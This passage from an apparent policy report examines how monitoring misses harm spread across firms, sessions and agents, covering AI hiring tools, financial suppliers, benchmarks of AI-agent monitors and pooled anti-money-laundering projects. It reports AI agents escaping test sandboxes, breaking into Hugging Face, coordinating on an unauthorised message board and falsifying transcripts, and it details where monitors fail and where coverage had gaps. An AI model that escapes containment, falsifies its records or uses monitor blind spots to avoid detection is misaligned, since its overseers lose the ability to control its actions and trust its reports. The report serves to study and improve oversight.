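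They compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied as often as independent decisions would predict. The jobs and methods differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the shared supplier mattered. No applicant in a simulated sample failed all 495 pymetrics models tested, but people would have needed about 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

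In the same records, selection rates for racial groups met the usual US test for possible discrimination when all positions were pooled. Under that test, each group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. When each position was tested separately, about 11% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software appears to let auditors merge data from many employers, which would hide such failures.

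Bommasani and colleagues explain why US employment regulators could not have found the repeated rejections in their own data. Employers report anonymous totals, so regulators cannot follow one applicant from company to company. The people rejected everywhere may also share no protected characteristic, in which case discrimination law gives regulators no obvious reason to investigate. The supplier has the linked records, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get them. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, but the results may discourage other suppliers from doing the same.

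Newer models may make the problem worse while making better individual decisions. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten language models pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as intended. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models would usually turn down rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it.

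Most of that increase came from models agreeing about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But the rate was higher for older candidates (20.1%) than for younger ones (14.5%). The profiles were short and artificial, so the percentages may not hold in real recruitment. Bone and colleagues conclude that individual firms can hardly identify such a pattern, and that central regulators should run standardised audits to measure how closely different firms' biases match.

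### Many banks, one supplier

Firms that rely on the same AI supplier can fail together, but inspecting them one by one may not reveal that they share it. For example, a regulator might visit 30 banks that each buy their fraud checks, customer chatbot and loan software from three different companies. Each bank appears to have spread its risk, but most of those companies may rent the same AI model. To discover this, the regulator needs to get each company's list of its own suppliers and compare the lists across all 30 banks.

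Financial authorities do not yet have good data on which AI services firms depend on. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, reported in October 2025 that most of them were at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. It pointed to gaps in the data, a lack of common definitions and the difficulty of judging which AI services are critical to a firm. Authorities often collect data through surveys, but a bank can't report a dependency that its supplier has not disclosed.

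A regulator may lack the power to examine the companies that supply AI to the firms it oversees. In May 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that the National Credit Union Administration could not examine credit unions' technology suppliers, although credit unions increasingly depend on them for AI. Federal banking regulators can examine banks' suppliers. The auditors repeated their 2015 recommendation that Congress give the credit union regulator the same power.

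The European Union has gone furthest in matching the records. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and send it to their supervisors. Standard company codes link entries in the registers. In November 2025, the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets used these registers to designate 19 critical suppliers. They included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business was making AI models.

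An EU authority can now inspect a designated supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses, national supervisors can ultimately make financial firms stop using it, though that threat is least believable for the most important suppliers. The registers cover only subcontractors that underpin services for a firm's critical or important functions, so the model inside a less important product may not appear.

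The UK's regime for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and the financial regulators can then set resilience rules for them and demand information from them directly. A year later the Treasury had designated none, and a parliamentary committee urged it to include major AI and cloud providers. Without a designation, the regulators have to work mainly through the banks, and a bank may have no contract with the company that makes the model.

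## Monitors that each see part of an AI agent's behaviour

A lender that cannot inspect its supplier's model can still check what its own agent does. People don't have time to read everything an agent writes, so the checking is usually done by a monitor, which scores how suspicious the agent's messages and actions look. When a score passes a threshold, the monitor can stop the agent or send the case to a human reviewer. What the monitor can find depends largely on how much it reads before scoring.

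| What the monitor covers | What it can catch | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message or action | An openly harmful request, or a payment to a blocked account | Harm that builds up over several steps | Little: short texts, quick checks, few personal data |
| One session | Ordinary steps that together lead to harm | Anything that continues in another session | Repeated reading of the same conversation |
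| One account | Behaviour that repeats over days or weeks | Activity spread over several accounts | Long personal histories, and more chances of a false alarm |
| One organisation's agents | Agents that affect each other, and patterns across customers | Events inside other companies | Much more data to store and more flags to review |
| Several organisations' agents | Patterns that no company could find in its own records | Organisations that do not take part | Slow agreements, and the risk of exposing confidential data |

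The first three kinds of monitor would miss the steering in the loan example, because each customer's history shows only a person who needed money and got a lawful loan. The money-management company could find the pattern by comparing customers, but only if it kept the text of their emails with their loan records. In the example it keeps no email text, so even a monitor that covered all its agents could not make that comparison.

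### From one message to a whole session

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by three properties. Its view is the part of the record it reads, its cadence is the set of points at which it gives a score, and its scoring function turns what it has read into a number. If the record up to message t is

τₜ = (m₁, m₂, …, mₜ),

then a per-message monitor has the view {mₜ}, the latest message alone, and a cumulative monitor has the view τₜ, everything so far.

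One study used a benchmark of about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work to compare monitors that each see part of an agent's behaviour. In some transcripts, requests that each look harmless add up to a harmful result. In others, the agent obeys a harmful instruction found in a tool's output, such as an email. The rest are harmless, or show the agent refusing.

The benchmark also measures timing, since a flag is of little use after the harm is done. A flag counts as timely only if it falls within the "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In the results below, all monitors run on Google's Gemma 4, and false alarms are limited to 10% of harmless transcripts.

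| What the monitor reads and judges | Gradual harm: caught | Gradual harm: timely flag | Tool instruction: caught | Tool instruction: timely flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole session, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| The whole session, judging what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% | No usable setting | No usable setting |
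| Quotations that another model selects from the session | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both monitors judge the agent's action and differ mainly in how much they read. Reading the whole session cut the share of gradual harm that was missed from about 22% to 6%.

The third monitor reads just as much but fails on tool instructions. Even at its strictest setting, it raised false alarms on 63% of the harmless transcripts. In those transcripts, the agent ignores the same harmful instruction that appears in the harmful ones, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction instead of the agent's response cannot tell the two apart. Pramod and colleagues cite research by Arike and colleagues, who found that monitors often do better with less information. The monitor that works from selected quotations builds on that idea and had the best timing on gradual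 harm.

Even that monitor gave no timely flag for half of the gradual harm. Most of the untimely flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Counting flags up to four messages before the window opened as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors checked. An early flag may be welcome if it only prompts someone to take a look, but it is a problem if it shuts down a session before anyone has done anything wrong.

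Refusals caused more false alarms. When an agent refused a harmful request as soon as it reached the point of acting on it, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most models tested.

The advantage of the session view looks solid, but the timing figures are less certain. One AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools. AI raters decided where gradual harm began, and when two different models rated the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. Choosing the alarm threshold on separate data lowered the timely share for gradual harm by about 12 percentage points on average.

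The per-message monitor probably did as well as it did because single messages in the benchmark often contain clues. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) found that without such clues, changing what the monitor could see restored detection, but strengthening a classifier that read one piece at a time did not. This fits the limit on detectors explained earlier.

### What the wider view costs

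Companies pay for each token, which is a word or part of a word, that a monitor reads or writes. A per-message monitor reads each message once. A cumulative monitor rereads the conversation at every check, so the total amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of messages.

In a session of 72 messages of equal length, the per-message monitor reads 72 messages' worth of text. A cumulative monitor that rereads the session so far after every message reads 1 + 2 + … + 72 = 2,628 messages' worth, more than 36 times as much. Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is smaller in practice, because real monitors skip some messages and messages vary in length.

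Checking less often saves money but delays flags. If the cumulative monitor checked after every tenth message and once at the end, it would read the equivalent of 352 messages, but a flag could come nine messages late. In the benchmark's tool-instruction cases, the harm window was typically two messages long, so most of those flags would come after the damage.

Monitoring takes enough computing power to affect how laboratories use their computers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a remark quoted in the newsletter thezvi that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems as well as to alignment research.

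Reviewers' time is even more limited. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and uses the second monitor in the table. It would catch about 94 of the harmful sessions and flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would read more than 1,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one. Reviewing 2% of cases, the share assumed in earlier research on controlling untrusted AI models, would still mean reading 20,000 sessions a day. A large service therefore needs a far stricter threshold than the benchmark's, or further automated checks before human review.

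Reviewers with too many cases tend to trust the machine and approve by reflex. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. It also suggests slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. This test matters because a review process can stop working long before anything visibly goes wrong.

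### Accounts and the people behind them

Some harm builds up over several sessions. A customer might ask the loan agent for £200 every Friday, and each time the agent finds a lawful loan that pays off the previous one and leaves a little over. Each session looks sensible on its own, but the account's history shows that the debt keeps growing.

More history alone may not be enough for a monitor to find such patterns. Pramod and colleagues describe an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an unwanted task built up over several changes to a program. Monitors that only received more history missed it, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

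False alarms also accumulate. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions and treats an account as suspicious after a single flag, an innocent person with 20 sessions has an 18% chance of a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Often the errors won't be independent. A security researcher whose ordinary work looks alarming may set off the monitor every week, and a rule that waits for several flags would not protect that person.

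Account monitoring requires the company to keep months of a user's messages, or at least a summary of them, which thieves could steal or staff could misuse. It also assumes that each account belongs to one person. The money-management company may have a single account with the model maker and serve thousands of customers through it. The model maker could then mistake 50 people's separate loan requests for one person's strange behaviour, or fail to notice that one of those people keeps coming back.

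### Agents that one organisation controls

In August 2026, the Gradient Institute set out three tiers of agent systems in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which it prepared for the Australian government's AI Safety Institute. The tiers differ in the rules that all the interacting agents share.

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations' agents interact under an agreement or a platform's rules.
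- **Open environments:** agents deal with strangers, and no central authority governs them all.

When a single organisation governs all the agents, it can in principle read every log and stop every agent. But no single log contains the full chain of reasoning, because the agents plan and decide in separate contexts and share only some of their results.

Suppose the money-management company builds its loan service from three agents. The first reads in an email that the customer has lost their job, and passes on the word "urgent". The second acts on that word and chooses a fast, expensive lender. The third fills in the application form. An investigator who reads only the second agent's log will find a reasonable response to an urgent request. The reason for the urgency is in the first log, and the cost to the customer is in the third.

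Pramod and colleagues extend the cumulative view to this situation. Each agent has its own record. When one agent asks another for something, the message appears in the first agent's record as an outgoing message and in the second's as a user's request. An organisation that controls all the agents can merge their records chronologically and run a cumulative monitor on the result. If it controls only some of them, it can see what its agents send to the others and what comes back, but nothing in between.

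Harm can spread across agents just as it can across messages. A monitor that reads each agent's record separately can miss it, like a monitor that reads a single session one message at a time. Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the coordinating agent, whose record contains every request it sent out. They did not test this suggestion, because the benchmark covers only single agents. The coordinator's record also lacks the other agents' reasoning, and some systems have no coordinator.

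Even with complete logs, reviewers may be unable to tell which agent caused the harm. The decisive step may be hard to find among thousands of others, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats missing records and hard-to-find steps as problems for better record-keeping to solve, but when there is no decisive step, only the agents as a group can be said to have caused the harm. The paper recommends that companies log every handover between agents in a form people can read, and test reviewers by asking them to reconstruct completed jobs.

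For most companies, this problem is still in the near future. The Gradient Institute consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that systems of deliberately connected agents were rare. Where several agents worked together, usually only one was active at a time, and it received the full context from the previous one.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its two investigators worked at OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

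Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the evidence in this investigation was mostly text the agents had written, in about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better-hidden changes. The investigators also could not question the main model involved. They faced these limits even though every agent belonged to OpenAI, which should have made this the easiest kind of investigation.

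The server logs of the company the agents broke into could provide an independent check on the transcripts, but those logs belong to a different organisation.

### Agents from different organisations

Under federated governance, each organisation keeps its own logs, and these do not connect across organisations unless the participants arranged this beforehand. In one of the Gradient Institute's examples, a company allows its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace. During the negotiation, the company realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000.

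The buyer's records would show an unauthorised purchase, while the seller's would show an ordinary sale. The buyer can stop its own agent but has to go through the marketplace's dispute process to cancel the deal. Disputes of this kind between people are familiar, but agents can commit a company to many such deals before anyone notices the first.

To reconstruct what happened, investigators need a shared way to identify agents and a log that no participant can secretly change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that each organisation cryptographically sign the entries for its own agents. A signature shows who vouched for an entry and makes the account harder to change later, but it does not prove that the entry was true.

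Monitoring also weakens at the boundary between companies, because a company can see everything its own agents do and still not know what larger pattern they belong to. If thousands of shopping agents all move to the cheapest supplier, that supplier may respond by raising its price. The agents then all move to the next supplier, and the cycle repeats. Each company would see its agent doing what the customer asked, while prices across the market became unstable.

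Only somebody with data from many participants, such as the platform's operator, could recognise this. The operator could slow transactions down, or pause them automatically as stock exchanges do in a crash. Participants could also require each other to report incidents. Delays give people time to intervene, but they also slow down every honest transaction. Companies may also not want a platform to know how their agents make decisions.

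Open environments have no platform, so an agent may deal with a counterparty whose owner nobody can identify and which may return under a different name after causing trouble. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. An overseer who counted agents there would learn little about how many independent parties were involved.

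An investigator in this tier can often trace events only as far as the edge of the deploying organisation's systems. That organisation can restrict its agent's tools, treat everything the agent receives as untrustworthy, and shut the agent down, but it cannot compel anyone else to keep logs or hand them over. Companies can share warnings and adopt common standards, but those measures cover only the companies that choose to take part.

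If a failure spreads through a tool that many companies use, no single operator can stop it everywhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one. Limited visibility is only part of the problem, because even an operator with excellent evidence might hesitate to interrupt thousands of other companies' agents if it could be liable for their losses.

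### How laboratories combine their signals

AI laboratories monitor their own staff's use of agents as well as their customers', and they combine several kinds of monitor because no single kind is cheap, quick and accurate at once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers for internal use. The lowest is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read signals inside the model as it runs. The three above it are a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, after which people respond to what remains.

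The order presumably lets the checks that use few resources cover most of the traffic and saves the more demanding ones for a small part of it. The sequence also combines different kinds of evidence, since a probe does not rely on what the agent writes about itself. In the Hugging Face case, as far as Henry could tell from the published reports, nobody had examined the model's internal signals. In any such sequence, a case that the lower layers wrongly dismiss may never reach the better ones. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic, which could reveal some of these misses.

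Monitoring also changes over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes (closed test environments) during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and safeguards that work at scale once customers have it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds monitoring during training, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. OpenAI has reason not to rely on tests, because when it gave staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, it observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not shown. Agents that run for longer also produce longer sessions, which take more work to read in full.

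Anthropic has published methods for finding patterns across many sessions. In its Clio system, described in December 2024, a model summarises each conversation without identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Staff then look at groups above a minimum size. Combining evidence across conversations in this way helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

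In February 2025, Anthropic described a related method for agents that operate computers. A model summarises each interaction, and a second step summarises those summaries, so that reviewers can notice harm that exists only across many interactions, such as fraudulent ad clicks.

Summaries are quicker to read than full transcripts and expose less about individuals, but they leave things out. A summary such as "helped a customer find a loan quickly" would hide the steering because it omits the email and the interest rate. A minimum group size protects privacy but can hide a rare, serious case. The designers therefore have to guess in advance which details will matter.

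None of these methods works on activity that never reaches a monitor. In its account of the July incident, which Henry quotes, OpenAI concludes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI was judging its own system and knew in hindsight what to look for. If it is roughly right, the main problem was that the monitoring was not running.

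For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks from 21 July, with access to the company's code and staff. They found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

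Coverage of ordinary internal use was higher but uneven. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that staff ran on the company's stronger models through a more general interface, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the testers have not verified this. METR (2026) also found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring during a three-week test in March.

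### What laboratories tell each other

A laboratory can combine everything it knows about its own agents and still miss a group that uses several companies' models. The main formal channel for companies to share such information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. Since March 2025, its members have had an agreement to warn each other privately about flaws in their models, about people trying to exploit them, and about dangerous new abilities.

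A warning from one forum member could prompt another to search its records for the same group. As far as is publicly known, however, members share findings but not continuous records of what agents do, so the forum does not act as a cumulative monitor across companies. A member has to recognise a threat before it can warn the others, so a pattern that looks normal to every member would go unnoticed.

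Laboratories also exchange information in public. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Such tests may reveal behaviour that a company's own tests miss, but they don't show what customers' agents are doing. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had observed over the previous six months. Public reports also reach small developers and regulators outside the forum, but the company decides what to disclose.

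No one appears to have published a measurement of whether any of this has prevented harm. The forum's members could measure its effect by tracking how many warnings matched something in their own records and how much sooner the warnings led them to find it. Even rough figures would be useful, because outsiders cannot currently tell whether the forum receives few warnings, receives many and ignores them, or regularly stops attacks.

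Incident reports are also scarce. General incident databases mostly record harms that are already public, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, while companies may keep quiet about failures they find internally to protect their reputations. The cases most useful to other companies may be those a monitor caught in time, which are also the easiest to keep secret.

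## What pooled monitoring has detected in finance

Researchers have measured what banks can find by pooling their records, but AI overseers have published almost no such measurements. A bank sees its own customers' accounts but little of what those customers do elsewhere, so it has much the same problem as a monitor that covers one company's agents. Finance also has a famous failure in which each bank saw only its own part, although better information sharing alone might not have prevented it.

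### One client, many banks

Archegos Capital Management invested the family fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. In March 2021 it collapsed within a week, and the banks it traded with lost more than $10 billion.

Archegos mostly used swaps in which a bank pays the client any gain on a chosen share, and the client pays a fee and covers any fall in its price. The bank usually buys the share to cover what it may owe. The client puts down only a deposit, called margin. The *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022), filed against Archegos by the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, gives a simplified example in which a client deposits $10 million to gain exposure to $100 million of shares.

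The SEC, the US securities regulator, put Archegos's exposure at $10 billion in March 2020 and $160 billion at its peak a year later. Archegos spread its trades across at least eight banks, and the CFTC alleged that each one "saw only a fraction" of the total. Credit Suisse had about $27 billion of exposure on 23 March 2021. Several banks had bought large amounts of the same few shares, so they would all try to sell them at once if Archegos failed.

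That week the shares fell sharply, and the banks demanded more than $13 billion in extra margin, far more than Archegos had. On a joint call on the evening of 25 March, Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley $1 billion and UBS $774 million. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses.

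The missing joined view only required adding up Archegos's positions at each bank, share by share. US rules requiring dealers to report such swaps to a central repository took effect only in November 2021, and the Consolidated Audit Trail, the US record of share and options orders, doesn't cover swaps. The banks therefore asked Archegos for the total, and the CFTC alleged that Archegos misled them about its largest positions and its available cash. A New York jury convicted Hwang and the finance chief, Patrick Halligan, of fraud in July 2024. The overseers relied on a source controlled by the party they were watching, as with the loan agent that writes its own log.

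### What Credit Suisse already knew

The CFTC argued that the banks would have restricted Archegos's trading if they had known its full positions. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the bank's board commissioned from a law firm, gives reason to doubt this. After more than 80 interviews, the investigators concluded that the risks had been "in plain sight" since at least September 2020.

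In 2019, Credit Suisse cut the margin on Archegos's new swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. The margin deposit was also fixed in dollars, so if a share doubled in price, the deposit halved as a percentage of the position. By August 2020, the bank estimated it could lose about $530 million if Archegos defaulted, against a limit of $20 million. Archegos was also far over a second limit, based on a simulated market crash. Staff replaced the crash with a milder "Bad Week" scenario, and Archegos still exceeded the limit.

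On 8 March 2021, a senior committee at Credit Suisse learned that Archegos's swap positions at the bank were worth $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client. The committee decided to ask for another $250 million if talks about margin made no progress. A proposal the bank had already sent to Archegos would have required about $1.3 billion. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank instead paid Archegos $2.4 billion of excess margin that Archegos had asked to withdraw.

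At least one person also saw the danger outside the bank's own records. In February, an analyst who knew that Archegos held similar positions elsewhere warned a manager that if one of them ran into trouble, all the brokers would try to get out at once. The manager did not tell more senior executives. Archegos was therefore both a compositional blind spot across the banks and an action gap inside Credit Suisse, which fixing the blind spot would not have closed.

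Information was also divided within the bank. Traders and their risk staff spoke to Archegos regularly, while a separate credit department knew Archegos's cash reserves and net worth. Risk committees worked from data that was four to six weeks old, even though the portfolio was growing quickly.

Sharing the total late could also have caused damage. The same analyst pointed out that if all the brokers noticed the risk and raised their margins at once, they might force the collapse they feared. After the default, the banks discussed sending their positions to an independent third party that would limit how fast each could sell. Lawyers on the calls read a script reminding everyone not to disclose positions. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank declined to take part, and only Credit Suisse, UBS and Nomura agreed to coordinate their sales. The time to agree on sharing was probably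 a year earlier, when nobody needed to sell, because a bank that sells first gets a better price.

### Project Aurora: joining banks and countries

Money laundering is a better test of pooled monitoring because criminals often move money through several banks so that no single bank can follow it. In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, tested how much a wider view would help.

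Researchers created the data by simulating two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, using 29 financial institutions in six countries, and then adding two kinds of money laundering. In complex layering, money spreads out through many accounts and then converges. In smurfing, criminals split the money into amounts small enough to avoid reporting rules.

They compared ordinary rules, such as flagging payments near a reporting threshold, with four machine-learning methods. They tested each method on one bank's data, then on one country's, then on all six countries'. The best was a graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of connections between accounts as well as from the accounts themselves.

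| Data and method | Launderers found | False alarms, compared with one bank's rules |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, rules | Up to 25% | – |
| One bank, machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% fewer |
| Six countries joined, graph neural network | About 80% | More than 75% fewer |
| Six countries joined, with privacy protection | About 75% | About 80% fewer |

BIS reports that pooled monitoring with privacy protection performed three times better than rule-based monitoring. That comparison changes both the detection method and the range of data. Machine learning more than doubled detection before banks shared any data, so pooling accounts for perhaps half of the improvement. A bank that looked only at the overall figure might set up an international data pool when new software would have given it much of the benefit.

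A joined database is of limited use to a monitoring method that cannot follow connections. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, improved only slightly with more data, as did a method that looks for unusual accounts.

BIS reports only how much false alarms fell, which makes it hard to judge how many remain. Suppose 200 of a bank's customers are launderers, and its rules flag 1,000 customers, of whom 50 are launderers and 950 are innocent. A system that found 75% of the launderers and cut false alarms by 80% would flag 150 launderers and 190 innocent customers. Investigators would have 340 customers to review instead of 1,000, but more than half would still be innocent.

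The researchers also tested arrangements that shared less data, using encryption, added noise and joint model training. When banks in one country pooled protected data, they found about 60% of launderers. In the most decentralised version, the banks trained a model together without sharing any payment data. This helped each bank find more launderers among its own customers, but it often missed the links between them, and it cut false alarms by only 40%, about as much as machine learning in a single bank. The banks had shared what they had learned about laundering in general but had not compared records of the same money.

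Aurora tested pooled monitoring under favourable conditions. Both laundering patterns involved networks of accounts, every institution used the same data fields, no data were missing, and the criminals did not change their methods. The 80% figure is best treated as what pooled monitoring can achieve when the harm is spread widely and the records are compatible. BIS announced a second phase in July 2025 to try the technology on real cases, but it has not yet posted results on the project's page.

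### Project Hertha: a smaller gain against a stronger baseline

*Project Hertha*, a joint experiment by the BIS and the Bank of England published in June 2025, examined whether the operator of a payment system could help banks without taking over their monitoring. Payment systems already carry transfers between banks, and their operators can see both ends of each one.

This experiment also used synthetic data but was much larger, with 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks and 308 million transactions over a year. Researchers added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. They trained the models on seven of the types, using the first nine months of data, and the test included the other three, which were absent from training.

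Each bank could see everything about its own customers, including cash and card payments. The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer and coded identifiers for the two accounts. In the combined arrangement, the payment system sent banks a risk score for each account, and each bank added the score to the inputs of its own model. The figures below are for the same kind of machine-learning model in each arrangement.

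| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar laundering types | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New laundering types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

BIS reports an overall improvement of 12% relative to what banks found alone. In absolute terms, the improvement is about five percentage points overall and about eight for new types of laundering. Every arrangement flagged the same number of accounts, so each extra criminal account found meant one fewer false alarm.

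This result is much less impressive than Aurora's, but it is probably a better guide to what a well-run bank would gain. The banks in Hertha had good software from the start, and the schemes tested included some that used few accounts or moved money as cash, which are hard to spot in payment system data. For some complex schemes with many accounts across several banks, the system's scores doubled detection accuracy, so the average across all crimes understates how useful a joined view can be for detecting schemes like these.

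Hertha also qualifies the earlier finding that pooling alarms doesn't help, which applied to two regulators whose alarms came from separate totals. The payment system calculates its score from linked transfers, so that single score can reflect information that no bank has. Relying on it alone worked less well than the banks' own monitoring. Taking the higher of the two scores helped less than letting each bank's model learn from past investigations how much weight to give the payment system's score.

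The number of false alarms depended on how many accounts the operator chose to flag. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong. When it cast the net widely enough to catch 51% of illicit accounts, 73% were wrong. (Reports on real banks have put the share of false alarms as high as 95%.)

Models that had no confirmed cases to learn from and looked only for unusual behaviour performed worst. They found 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for a model trained on past cases, and more than nine in ten of their flags were wrong. Training on past cases helped even with new types of laundering unlike those cases, raising the share found from 5% to 31%.

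Both projects depend on simulated criminals, and experts had to imagine how those criminals would behave. Launderers who know that a payment system monitors transfers could switch to cash or cryptocurrency. BIS still lists Hertha as ongoing, with Chile's central bank as a partner, but the project page includes no results from real customers.

### Singapore shares after a warning sign

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched a platform called COSMIC with six large banks in April 2024. The banks use it to share information about business customers that may be involved in shell-company abuse, illicit trade finance or payments for weapons programmes. A 2023 law permits this sharing despite the banks' usual duty of confidentiality.

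A bank may share information about a customer only when the customer's warning signs cross a set threshold. It can then ask another bank for information, offer information without being asked, or place an alert about a customer it has decided to drop. Sharing was voluntary at first, and a bank must still make its own assessment before closing an account.

A trading company might borrow from two banks against the same shipment. If one bank notices that the invoice looks odd, it can ask the other through COSMIC and discover the double borrowing. If the paperwork looks normal to both, neither has a reason to ask. COSMIC can turn a weak suspicion into a strong one, but it is poorly suited to detecting harm that looks normal to every bank. The advantage of sharing information only on suspicion is that most customers' records stay with their own banks.

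There appears to be no public measurement of how much laundering the banks found through COSMIC that they would otherwise have missed. Counting the messages would not measure this, because banks may exchange many warnings about customers they already intended to report. Singapore could get a better estimate by checking how often information from another bank changed the outcome of an investigation.

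### The Netherlands looked for patterns first

In 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to search their combined payments for suspicious patterns. The banks replaced customers' identities with codes and concentrated on business accounts. TMNL sent its alerts back to the banks, which investigated them. BIS cited TMNL in 2023 as an example of banks working together to detect financial crime.

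This design could find the double borrower or a laundering network even if no bank had been suspicious, but only by examining payments from large numbers of customers who had done nothing wrong. A Dutch bill would have given joint monitoring a firmer legal basis and extended it to individuals. In 2022, the country's data protection authority warned that the bill would permit mass surveillance by banks, and that people could lose access to their accounts because of a mistaken flag.

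In 2024 the banks decided to wind TMNL down because of that year's EU anti-money-laundering regulation. The regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, allows banks to form information-sharing partnerships but largely limits them to higher-risk customers. TMNL also needed data on ordinary customers' payments to recognise unusual ones.

It is hard to judge from the closure whether TMNL worked, because its owners did not publish results comparable with Aurora's or Hertha's. The lack of comparable results made TMNL harder to defend, since legislators had a clear account of the loss of privacy across millions of payments but only a general promise of better detection.

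### What AI overseers can borrow

Payment records are unusually easy to link. When money moves between two banks, both record the same amount at about the same time, and the account numbers link the two records. The loan agent's activity is harder to link because the email service identifies the customer by an address, the comparison service may have only a session number, and the lender has an application number. An AI version of Aurora would have to solve this problem before it could train a model, and its results would probably be worse than Aurora's until it did.

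AI overseers also have fewer confirmed cases than laundering investigators do. Investigators have studied laundering for decades, yet Hertha's untrained models were nearly useless. A regulator that pooled agents' logs and used software to look for anything strange should expect a similar flood of false alarms. It could start with simulated cases, as BIS did, or with confirmed incidents from companies. Either would help more if the companies later told the regulator which flags were right.

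Hertha's arrangement may be the easiest to copy, because the operator uses data it already holds. A marketplace for AI agents or a large model maker also sees activity from many companies. Either could send each company a risk score for its own agents and leave the investigation to that company. A model maker would be in a weaker position than a payment system, though, because it sees what an agent writes but often not what happens afterwards.

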